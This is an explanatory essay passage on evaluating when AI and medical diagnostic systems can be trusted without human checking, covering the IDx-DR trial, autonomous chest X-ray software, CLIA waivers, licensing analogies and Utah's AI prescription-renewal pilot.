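At low prevalence, a small drop in specificity can greatly increase the share of positive results that are false. If specificity were 99.9% instead of 99.98%, more than half of the positive results in the first row would be false.

The FDA tells everyone who tests positive on the over-the-counter OraQuick HIV test to confirm the result in a medical setting. Scientific American's *Over-the-counter OraQuick HIV test* reports that the agency considered whether users would seek medical follow-up as well as whether the test was accurate. The FDA doesn't treat a negative result as final either. The test detects antibodies, which can take about three months to appear, so someone who has taken a recent risk should test again later. Users can apply this condition because they know whether they have taken such a risk.

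An AI developer could likewise stop advising users to check one verdict while still advising them to check another. Suppose a chatbot tells people whether they may send an item by post, and 1% of the items they ask about are banned. It recognises 95% of the banned items and wrongly rejects 2% of the permitted ones. In 10,000 answers, it says "no" 293 times and is wrong 198 times, or 68% of the time. It says "yes" 9,707 times and is wrong five times. The overall error rate of 2% is far from the rate for either verdict. People who get a "no" should ask at the counter before giving up, while most people who get a "yes" would gain little by asking. Whether five wrong "yes" answers are acceptable still depends on how serious they are.

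### The trial behind IDx-DR

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI system that could make a diagnosis without a clinician's interpretation. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. Early treatment works best, but fewer than half of US patients have the recommended eye examinations. With IDx-DR, staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes. Within seconds, the software reports that it has detected more than mild disease, that it hasn't, or that the images are too poor to judge.

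Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 primary care sites to test the system. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes, and three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these by majority vote without seeing the software's results.

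IDx, the company behind the system, paid for the trial, so the trial's protections against bias matter. An outside firm locked the software beforehand and denied IDx access to the results until the data were final. The researchers had also set the criteria for success in advance, with input from the FDA. They had to show that sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%, and they planned the trial expecting true figures of at least 85% and 82.5%. When too few patients with the disease enrolled, a statistician who couldn't see any verdicts switched recruitment towards people with high blood sugar, as the plan provided.

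The table shows the results for the 819 participants who had both a verdict from the software and a grade from the readers.

| Software's verdict | Readers found more than mild disease | Readers did not |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 65 |
| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%), so the system passed. But the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the trial did not establish that the true sensitivity is above 85%.

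About 27% of the software's positive results were false, but an eye specialist examines everyone it refers. Only 4% of its negative results were false, but nobody checks those until the patient's next examination, ideally a year later. Most of the missed cases were not urgent. The software flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form of retinopathy, though it missed three of the 19 whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina.

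The system misses one case in eight and nobody double-checks its results, but eye doctors often missed more. In three earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, eye doctors who examined the retina directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale. If half of all patients have an examination and the doctor finds 73% of the cases among them, only about 37% of all cases are found. A system that finds 87% would do better even if only half of patients used it, and it is easier to reach people who are already at their doctor's office.

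The software could not judge the images of 33 participants, about 4% of those the readers had graded. Ten of the 33 had the disease. Counting those ten as misses would lower the sensitivity from 87% to 83%, but that would be too harsh, because the software had not cleared these patients and staff knew they needed another examination. The readers' grades were missing for another 40 participants. When the researchers recalculated the results as if the software had been wrong about all 40, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, still above the required minimum.

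### What the maker accepted in return

The authorisation covers adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. It doesn't cover other eye diseases. The readers saw a possible sign of glaucoma in 11 participants, but the software flagged only five. An eye specialist looking for retinopathy might have noticed the other six. A patient who hears "no disease detected" may therefore be more reassured than the result justifies.

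According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker also takes on contractual liability that would otherwise fall on clinicians, "an innovative but exceptional arrangement". It would be hard to hold family doctors responsible for readings they can't check. By contrast, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that the instructions for most commercial radiology software make the health professional responsible for every decision.

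When the same company adapted the system to a cheaper handheld camera, it ran a new trial. The eye disease was the same, but the new camera takes one picture of each eye instead of two and captures less of the retina, so the earlier results no longer applied to the images the software received. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that researchers registered the tests in advance and recruited patients at eight primary care sites in 2023.

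### Software that signs off normal chest X-rays

Most chest X-rays in screening programmes are normal, and radiologists are in short supply. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit launched ChestLink, software that analyses chest X-rays autonomously. Sectra, a medical imaging company that bought Oxipit in April 2026, describes ChestLink in *Oxipit* as the first such software with a European Class IIb certificate, which covers medium- to high-risk devices. When ChestLink classifies an X-ray as normal, it writes and signs the report without a radiologist's reading. It sends all other X-rays to a radiologist.

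The best-known evidence comes from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* reports that ChestLink flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 72.3% for the radiologists' original reports. For critical abnormalities, the rates were 99.8% and 93.5%. ChestLink achieved this by also sending 72% of the normal X-rays to a radiologist, and it signed off only 130 X-rays in all.

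Ten of those 130 were abnormal, an error rate of almost 8% among reports that no radiologist would have seen. The rate was this high despite sensitivity above 99% because nearly three quarters of the X-rays in the study were abnormal. If only a fifth had been abnormal, the error rate among signed-off X-rays would have been about 0.8%. The figures also imply that one of the ten misses was critical. One critical miss in 130 gives an upper confidence bound of about 3.6%, so the study is too small to show that such misses are rare.

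Another study has the opposite pattern. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of similar software, including one of about a million X-rays in India. The table uses the review's counts. For the Indian study, Vasilev and colleagues reconstructed the counts from published percentages.

| Study | Abnormal X-rays that the software missed | Signed-off X-rays that were abnormal |
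|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 10 of 1,100 (0.9%) | 10 of 130 (7.7%) |
| India | 1,011 of 3,033 (33%) | 1,011 of about 1,010,800 (0.1%) |

The Indian system's sign-offs were 99.9% accurate, although it missed a third of the abnormal X-rays. Only 0.3% of the X-rays were abnormal, so a program that called every one of them normal would have been 99.7% accurate. Similarly, a chatbot that told everyone with a headache that the cause was harmless would nearly always be right but would miss every emergency. When the dangerous condition is rare, the developer therefore has to show both a low error rate and the share of dangerous cases its system catches.

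The choice of denominator can also make a system look better. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long trial of a different product on 63,083 X-rays at five UK hospital sites. The trial was silent, meaning the software's verdicts did not affect patients' care. Experts found 31 clinically important misses, which the paper reports as 0.05% of all the X-rays. But the software called only 12,422 of the X-rays normal, and those are the ones a hospital might stop checking. Among them, the rate was 0.25%, or one in 400.

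Vasilev and colleagues overstate the evidence for their conclusion that such systems are ready for clinical practice. Only two of the 11 studies collected data prospectively. Vasilev's own team ran the only large study under real-world conditions, and it reported almost perfect results. The share of X-rays that software could sort without a radiologist ranged from 15% to 99.8%, so a hospital can't predict its own results from the average. Oxipit deals with this by running ChestLink on a clinic's own X-rays before letting it work alone there, according to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*.

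Nash and colleagues report that UK law still requires a person to sign every X-ray report. They also cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI. In an informal poll by the Radiological Society of North America, 68% of respondents agreed that current AI isn't good enough to interpret chest X-rays alone (RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*).

*Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes a compromise that a clinic in Singapore has tried since January 2025. Its doctors may act at once on an X-ray that the software classifies as normal, and a radiologist's report follows by the next day. An AI developer could similarly have experts review answers soon after users receive them. The developer would learn how often unchecked answers are wrong in real use, and could still warn people about mistakes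 that take time to do harm.

### Laboratory tests in untrained hands

US law has a separate route for tests of blood, urine and other samples. Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), a laboratory needs a certificate, and most tests require qualified staff. But a doctor's office can get a certificate of waiver to run tests that are "simple" and have "an insignificant risk of an erroneous result". Tests the FDA has approved for home use qualify automatically, while makers of other tests have to apply.

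The FDA's *Recommendations for Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Waiver Applications* (2020) explains what the maker of a test should show when applying for a waiver. A simple test uses an unprocessed sample, needs no calibration or interpretation by the operator, and comes with instructions that a 12- or 13-year-old could read. The maker should list everything that could go wrong and, where possible, design the device to withhold a result when something does. The maker should then have at least nine untrained operators run the test across three or more typical sites. The operators get only the instructions that will come with the product, without coaching, and fit the testing around their usual work.

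In guidance from 2008, the FDA had also suggested sample sizes and limits. For a test that gives a number, the maker would usually compare at least 360 patients' samples with a laboratory method, with about 120 each in the low, medium and high ranges. It would define two zones before the study:

- The allowable error zone contains differences too small to matter. For haemoglobin, it extends 7% either side of the laboratory value. About 95% of results should fall inside it, with a lower confidence bound above 92%.
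- The erroneous result zone contains differences large enough to be dangerous. No results should fall inside it. With 360 samples, this gives an upper confidence bound just below 1%.

For a test with two outcomes, the FDA suggested at least 120 positive and 120 negative samples and 95% agreement with the laboratory on each group. It also asked for 120 borderline samples, half weakly positive and half weakly negative, because a test that does well on clear cases can still fail on borderline ones.

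These limits are looser than "insignificant risk" suggests. A test that agreed with the laboratory on 114 of 120 positive samples would meet the 95% target, but its true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. The 2020 guidance gives no fixed percentages. Under it, agreement should be higher where a wrong result would do more harm, which makes better sense but leaves more to negotiation.

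The newer guidance also lets makers measure the errors that inexperience adds by comparing untrained operators with trained ones using the same test. This comparison can't reveal errors in the test itself, because both groups would get the same wrong result, so the FDA relies on earlier studies for those. Industry groups and the agency have long disagreed about what Congress meant by accuracy, according to Citeline's *The Meaning Of 'Accurate'*. An AI developer needs evidence about both the system's errors and the errors users add, since the users in Bean's study did much worse than the chatbots did alone.

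A urine test for fentanyl that received a waiver in May 2026 shows how makers look for the point at which a product fails. According to the FDA's *CLIA Waiver by Application Approval Determination Decision Summary*, nine untrained operators, a nurse and eight medical assistants, tried the test at three doctors' offices. In separate stress studies, the maker dropped the analyser from a bench, ran it upside down and changed the amount of urine. It also inserted cassettes between 3 and 40 minutes after adding the sample. Results were accurate from 5 to 14 minutes, but the label sets a limit of 10. The analyser does not read expired or used cassettes.

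The gap between 10 and 14 minutes protects users who are a little late. An AI developer could leave a similar margin. If a chatbot summarises contracts accurately up to 30 pages but starts to miss clauses in longer ones, the developer might drop its advice to verify the summaries only for contracts of up to 20 pages.

### What these systems have in common

IDx-DR and the waived laboratory tests each have a narrow stated use. The FDA's *CLIA Waiver by Application Decision Summaries* lists more than 80 waivers since 2017, and nine are for tests that run on the same machine, the cobas Liat. Its makers had to show separately that untrained staff could use it to test for whooping cough, for flu and for chlamydia. A general-purpose model is more like the machine than like any one of those tests, so this precedent favours a separate claim for each domain.

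Both also need a reference standard based on better information than the product receives. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory study, ten percentage points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference, among other reasons, to the less skilled photographers in the trial and to how the laboratory study's reference standard was set. The experts in that study had graded the same flat images as the software, so they could miss swelling that only three-dimensional photographs would show. Graders who see only a chatbot's conversation have the same limitation.

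In both cases, people like the eventual users operate the product in the trial. This makes the results look worse but more representative of real use. The makers also set their thresholds in advance, as the FDA's rule for glucose monitors requires. IDx-DR had to beat 75% sensitivity, while the FDA's 2008 guidance suggested 95% agreement for a simple laboratory test. This difference is reasonable if most patients would otherwise go without an eye examination but could easily have a blood sample sent to a laboratory. An AI developer can justify a lower threshold this way only if it has evidence that its users have no better source of help.

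### Whether text can have a positive or negative result

A critic could object that none of this applies to a chatbot, because a paragraph of text is neither positive nor negative. The FDA's companion guidance, *Recommendations for Dual 510(k) and CLIA Waiver by Application Studies* (2020), partly supports the objection. It gives study designs for tests that produce a number or one of two results, and makers of any other kind of test have to consult the agency first.

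But people also had to create the two categories in medicine. Retinopathy develops gradually, and specialists grade it on a scale with many levels. The IDx-DR trial counted level 35 and above as disease. The line is even less clear for chest X-rays. Nash and colleagues point out that radiologists have no agreed definition of "normal", and that an X-ray normal for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease might not be normal for a healthy young one. ChestLink can still classify X-rays because its developers chose a definition. A chatbot's developer could do the same for many practical questions.

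Researchers have also found ways to grade free text. In a 2026 study, radiologists judged 88.4% of an AI's chest X-ray reports acceptable, compared with 89.2% of reports by radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*. The researchers also converted each report into a verdict on whether the X-ray showed an abnormality that called for referral. The AI's verdicts had higher sensitivity and lower specificity than the radiologists', according to ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026). A developer could use the same method for legal or financial answers by asking what a reasonable reader would do after reading each one.

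Reducing a report to a verdict leaves out the rest of its text. A report can correctly recommend a referral but also describe a comparison with an earlier X-ray when no comparison was made. Amy Hong, a Stanford radiologist, estimated in an RSNA interview that 15% to 20% of generated reports contain invented or unsupported statements. In Hong's comparison of four models, the share ranged from 5% to 55%. This may be why most of the radiologists surveyed in the 2026 study did not consider the AI's reports reliable enough to replace their own, even though they found nearly as many of them acceptable. ChestLink largely avoids the problem because it signs only normal reports, which contain few details to get wrong.

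A chatbot could begin its answer with one of a few fixed verdicts, such as "allowed", "not allowed" or "can't tell", and then explain it. The developer could measure the predictive value of each verdict and stop telling users to verify the ones that are reliable enough. It would still tell users to verify the explanation, and would have to test whether they understood the difference. Even a correct verdict can mislead someone who takes it to answer a broader question. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal.

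The objection holds where experts could not agree on the right answer even if they knew all the facts, such as whether to accept a job offer or how to comfort a grieving friend. Graders could say which answers they preferred, but they would have no reference standard for calling the others wrong, so nobody could calculate the sensitivity or specificity of a chatbot's advice. The developer could still check the facts in an answer, such as the notice period in a contract, and make a claim about those facts alone.

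## How experts are licensed, and AI trials built the same way

The makers of home tests and eye-screening software had to measure how often their products were wrong. Doctors and pilots never go through such a trial, but patients and passengers rely on their licences instead of checking their work. An AI system might be able to earn trust the same way, and in January 2026 Utah began testing that idea on repeat prescriptions.

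### What a licence adds to an expert's word

Most patients couldn't check a doctor's advice if they wanted to, and a second opinion only means trusting another doctor. They depend instead on the people who examined and trained the doctor, and who can still take the licence away. A licence has six main parts:

- Examination: US doctors must pass the three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Pilots take written tests and flight tests.
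- Supervised practice: after medical school, US doctors usually spend three to seven years treating patients as residents, under senior doctors. New airline pilots first carry passengers beside a training captain.
- Limited scope: a hospital decides which procedures each of its doctors may perform, and a pilot needs a separate qualification for each type of airliner.
- Renewal: doctors renew their licences every few years, usually with proof of further study. Airline pilots have to pass regular checks in a simulator.
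- Discipline: state medical boards investigate complaints and can fine a doctor or suspend or revoke the licence. They report these actions to a national database, so a doctor can't easily start afresh in another state.
- Personal liability: patients can sue a doctor whose carelessness harms them. Professionals can't pass this responsibility to a tool, which is why a lawyer has to check a chatbot's work before filing it.

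Examinations and supervised practice provide evidence that a person is competent. Discipline and liability give the person a reason to be careful when nobody is watching and to turn down cases beyond their skill. Pilots have an even stronger reason, since a crash could kill them too.

Licensed experts also work under checks their clients don't see. A pharmacist reviews a doctor's prescription, and a second pilot watches the first. Licensing means the client doesn't have to check the expert's work, but other people still do.

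### From watching to working alone

The Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate described in 2005 how supervisors come to trust a trainee. Ten Cate divided a doctor's work into "entrustable professional activities", tasks such as admitting a patient or draining fluid from a chest, which a supervisor can hand over as a whole. In each activity, the trainee moves through five levels:

1. The trainee watches.
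2. The trainee does the task with the supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee does the task with the supervisor close enough to come quickly.
4. The trainee works unsupervised.
5. The trainee supervises others.

A senior doctor on duty can let a trainee do a task alone on a particular night, but lasting permission to work unsupervised normally comes from a committee that pools the observations of many supervisors. Permission is specific to the task, so the same trainee can be at level 4 (unsupervised) for admitting patients and at level 2 (directly supervised) for draining chests. An AI developer follows the same principle when it drops its advice to check outputs in one domain and keeps it in another, but unlike a trainee, the developer usually makes the decision itself.

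Supervisors promote trainees on far less evidence than a machine should need. Suppose a committee lets a trainee work alone after ten successful procedures. By the formula for a test without errors, ten successes give an upper confidence bound of 26% on the failure rate. The committee's decision is still reasonable because it knows a lot about people. Someone who has done a procedure carefully ten times will probably do it much the same way the eleventh time, and will probably call for help if something looks odd. In later work, Ten Cate asks supervisors to judge directly whether a trainee will call for help, by considering the trainee's integrity and humility as well as skill.

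### Whether passing the same examination is enough

Language models have been able to pass written USMLE questions since 2023, which suggests a simple argument for trusting them:

1. People can reasonably act on the advice of a doctor who has passed the licensing examination without checking it.
2. An AI system has passed the same examination with a higher score than most doctors.
3. Therefore people can reasonably act on the system's advice without checking it.

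Premise 1 overstates the value of the examination. Even a graduate with the highest score in the country starts work under supervision. Candidates can pass with roughly 60% of their answers right, but nobody would trust a doctor who got 40% of real decisions wrong. Examiners can accept such a low mark because many questions are harder than everyday practice, and because they treat the score as a sign of much wider skill.

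The argument therefore depends on the unstated premise that a score predicts untested skills as well in an AI system as in people. Scores do have some predictive value in people. John Norcini and colleagues found in 2014 that hospital patients of foreign-trained doctors in Pennsylvania were slightly less likely to die if the doctor had scored higher on a USMLE step. This makes sense because candidates learn the tested and untested skills together. Someone who can work out a rare drug interaction has also spent years on hospital wards and can tell when a patient looks seriously ill, and examiners don't have to test skills that every candidate has.

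Skills that go together in people don't always go together in models. Zhou and colleagues found models that solved hard problems and failed at very easy ones, which is rare in people. In Bean's study, models working alone on complete written cases did far better than members of the public did with the models' help. A written examination gives candidates all the facts they need, so it can't show whether a model would have asked for them. In 2021 the USMLE dropped its test with actors playing patients, but medical schools and residency programmes still watch their trainees question patients. Nobody observes a model in a similar way unless a developer arranges it.

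The hidden premise could also be false in the model's favour, since a doctor's examination score doesn't show how the doctor performs at the end of a night shift, and a model doesn't get tired. But the developer doesn't need an examination to stand in for real work. It can grade a model on 30,000 cases of the task that users will rely on, which nobody can do with a doctor before the first day on the job. A high examination score is a good reason to begin such a test, but it doesn't replace the test.

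A mistaken licence also matters more for a widely used model, because an incompetent doctor endangers only that doctor's patients.

### Proposals to license AI as a clinician

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the US Congress, would let AI systems prescribe medicines without a person's approval. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) suggests licensing generative AI of this kind like a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant. It points out that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. A generative model has much broader skills, and one company may build it, another adapt it and a third extend it.

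Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, describes how each part of a clinician's licence would apply to an AI system. The system would first pass technical tests of defined skills, then serve a "residency" in accredited health systems. Its licence would specify what it may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. It would retake updated tests every year, and a digital board could put it on probation or suspend it. Supervising clinicians and their institutions would be liable while the system's licence was restricted or its tasks were risky. The developer would become liable as the system gained autonomy.

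Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more specific plan in *JAMA* in April 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI that an AI system for a rural clinic would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three USMLE steps. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. The licence would last a year or two and might let the system take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. A new federal office would run the scheme.

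The two plans differ over what to license. According to CHLPI, a health law centre at Harvard, the plan by Bressman and colleagues would give developers a licence for the base model. Bergman's plan would license one use in one setting. Bergman argues that clinical risk arises where people deploy a model, and that a vendor's good results don't guarantee good results with a hospital's own patients. The evidence favours the narrower licence, since instructions, tools and users all change how often a model's answers are wrong. Both plans require supervised practice after the examination and before the licence, so neither depends on the hidden premise alone.

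Replying to the first plan in an editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call it "a clever thought experiment" and raise two practical problems: deciding who is responsible for a system, and finding regulators with enough expertise. The first is difficult because suspending a doctor stops that person from practising, but a company whose model loses its licence could change the model slightly and apply again under another name. The board would have to discipline the company as well as the product.

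John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, objects more broadly that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability", not just answers (Fortune, 2026). Graders can test judgment and context if they design cases that require them. Better test results can't provide accountability, which is a matter of law and contracts.

Some US states are considering a much more permissive version. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced licensing bills, many based on a template from a think tank that favours AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The template, Cicero Institute's *The AI Medical Services Act* (2026), would create licences for four levels of autonomy, from giving information to acting alone. Companies could start with a two-year provisional licence, and the state would have to decide on a complete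 application within 90 days. The board would have 11 voting members, including one physician, and would need a two-thirds majority to restrict what AI may do. The template would also cap damages against companies with provisional licences for harms such as pain and suffering.

The bill would sensibly require AI to match or exceed human safety benchmarks, but it would also presume an AI service is permitted unless someone identifies a specific risk. Medical licensing starts from the opposite presumption. A new graduate can't treat patients alone just because nobody has found a fault yet. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute attributes the resistance to doctors' fears for their income. Some doctors may well have that motive, but it doesn't affect whether a particular system is safe.

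### How Utah's trial works

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can test a product under supervision. It used this power to let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

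The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the medicine. It can't start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. The approved list has about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

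A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares this with a national record of dispensed prescriptions, then asks about the condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal. If they don't, or if the patient asks for a person, it passes the case to a physician. The pharmacist can see that AI produced the renewal and can also refer it to a physician.

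Physicians' reviews become less strict in three phases, much like a trainee's progress from level 2 or 3 towards level 4.

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it goes to the pharmacy |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Published accounts don't always match these terms. Dinsmore, a law firm, says the first phase covers 250 renewals in each drug class, but the agreement requires 250 patients in total. The approved list has at least nine classes, so Dinsmore's version would mean at least 2,250 reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in the second phase, but the agreement requires a review of every renewal.

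### What 250 patients can show

If physicians found no errors in one renewal for each of the first 250 patients, the upper confidence bound on the error rate would be about 1.2%. Finding none in all 1,250 would lower the bound to about 0.24%, so up to 240 of every 100,000 renewals could still be wrong.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the drug, and the list ranges from allergy tablets to drugs that can cause internal bleeding. The list has about 190 drugs, so 250 patients provide little more than one case per drug on average. If people requested each drug equally often, three of the riskiest blood thinners on the list, apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, would account for about four of the 250 cases. Even if all four were free of errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be more than 50%. The first two phases can therefore show that the system works for common requests, but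 not that it is safe for each drug it may renew.

The agreement also sets no score that the system must reach before moving to the next phase. It only lists benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the AI. The state can therefore decide what is good enough after seeing the results, which a fixed limit is meant to prevent.

Utah corrected this in its second trial, in which the company Legion renews certain psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement between the AI and physicians on Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. These are real pass marks, but not very strict. A system could pass the first phase with four disagreements, which would put the upper bound on its true disagreement rate at about 3.6%. It could pass the second with nine, which would put the upper bound at about 1.6%.

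Both trials differ from medical training in who does the reviewing. A residency committee gains little by promoting a weak trainee, while Doctronic's own physicians review Doctronic's system. They may be honest, but their employer will benefit if the trial moves to the next phase. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that the state had no plans at the start for an independent evaluation. The state has since begun one.

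The evidence before launch was also indirect. Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The company's own scientists wrote the study, and it tested diagnosis, not renewals. A system that is good at diagnosing a sore throat may still fail to ask whether someone on a blood thinner has had black stools. The state was therefore relying on skill at diagnosis carrying over to renewals, which is close to the hidden premise about examinations. Bressman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have asked for data on renewals before the launch.

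### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the decisions to pass a case on. The table converts these percentages into cases per 1,000 requests.

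| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 655 | 65 |
| Pass to a physician | 193 | 87 |

Physicians agreed with about 85% of all decisions. Most of the disagreements were about excessive caution, which takes more of patients' time but is fairly safe. In the 65 cases where physicians disagreed with a renewal, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. This doesn't mean the renewal would have done harm.

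The figures also show that the system can distinguish suitable renewal requests from unsuitable ones. If the physicians would have renewed the 87 prescriptions where they thought the AI was too cautious, about 74% of all requests were suitable. They would therefore have agreed with about 74% of renewals by a program that approved everything, compared with 91% of Doctronic's.

A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare reports that 97% of the recommended renewals were approved by at least one of the two physicians. This figure is too favourable because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had accepted, so the second review could raise the score but not lower it. The physics tests in which reviewers rechecked only failed answers had the same problem. Even 97% is below Legion's first pass mark, though the two trials may not count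 disagreements in the same way.

The sample was also small. If it had included all 250 patients in the first phase, with one request each, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, and about five would have remained in dispute after the second look. With five disputes in 180 renewals, the upper bound on the dispute rate is almost 6%.

*Healthcare AI*, a slide deck the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, makes the stronger claim that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This comparison is useful because nobody should expect a system to agree with physicians more often than physicians agree among themselves. If two competent physicians differ on 9% of renewals, 91% agreement may be close to the best possible score.

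But equal agreement doesn't establish equal safety. Two physicians may differ mainly over borderline cases, while a system with the same overall agreement rate might handle those well but occasionally renew a drug that any physician would stop. The state's own analysis found that the disagreements generally posed mild risks, which is reassuring, but a small sample would probably miss a rare dangerous one.

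The reviewers also judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so, like graders who see only a chatbot's conversation, they could miss problems that the AI never asked about. To catch these omissions, physicians who haven't seen the AI's notes could interview a random sample of the patients themselves. The state could then compare the physicians' questions and decisions with the AI's.

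### The medical board's objection

Doctors on the state's medical licensing board learned of the trial only after it had started. On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 members. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at each renewal, because doses, side effects and other medicines change. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that patients' circumstances have often changed when they return after six months. For example, a patient on a blood thinner may have developed a stomach ulcer.

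The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They offered to share data with the board and involve it in assessing future trials.

The reply addresses the immediate concern, since a system adds little danger when a physician must approve every renewal. It doesn't address the objection to the third phase, in which most renewals would go out without a physician's approval. The American College of Physicians raised that objection in June 2026, when it opposed independent approvals by AI unless a physician reviews them at the time.

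In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a more substantial defence in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Critics wanted Doctronic to consult each patient's full medical record. The office replied that ordinary renewals often don't meet that standard either. Covering doctors approve queues of requests with little individual review, telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients they have never met, and a Utah pharmacist can give an emergency 30-day refill without asking the prescriber. The office also cited an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed.

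Existing practice is the right comparison, as it was for IDx-DR and eye examinations. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded two weaknesses in its argument. A pharmacist or emergency doctor can see the patient, and the system can't. The trial also covers long-term conditions, where a missing laboratory result matters most. Faster renewals can prevent only the deaths caused by delays in getting a prescription. In its spring update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office reported no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

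As a compromise on medical records, the office requires Doctronic to encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and to note the reason if they decline.

The board members' criticism changed the trial. The memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For the three blood thinners, it proposed questions about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, and planned surgery, and any "yes" would go to a physician. Patients would also need to see a physician at about 90 days and have current laboratory results. The experts who reviewed the list before launch had left flecainide on it, so the wider review by practising clinicians caught something they had missed.

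### Who answers for a bad renewal

Under the agreement, the state's licensing division won't take action against Doctronic for letting its AI renew prescriptions. It also won't discipline a clinician only for being the named prescriber on those renewals. This is fair to clinicians who never see the patient, but it means no individual risks a licence over a bad renewal. Patients keep every legal remedy they had, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the state offices involved.

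Doctronic's own terms of service, however, stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its memorandum, the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the trial, because Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement. In its slides for the medical board, the state listed changes to clarify liability among the improvements to the trial.

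Doctronic has an insurance policy for AI malpractice, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts haven't settled whether a company like Doctronic bears the responsibility that a prescribing doctor would. The trial began with exam-like evidence and supervised practice, but it was still uncertain how it would replace personal liability, which protects patients when the other parts of a licence fail.

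### The position in late 2026

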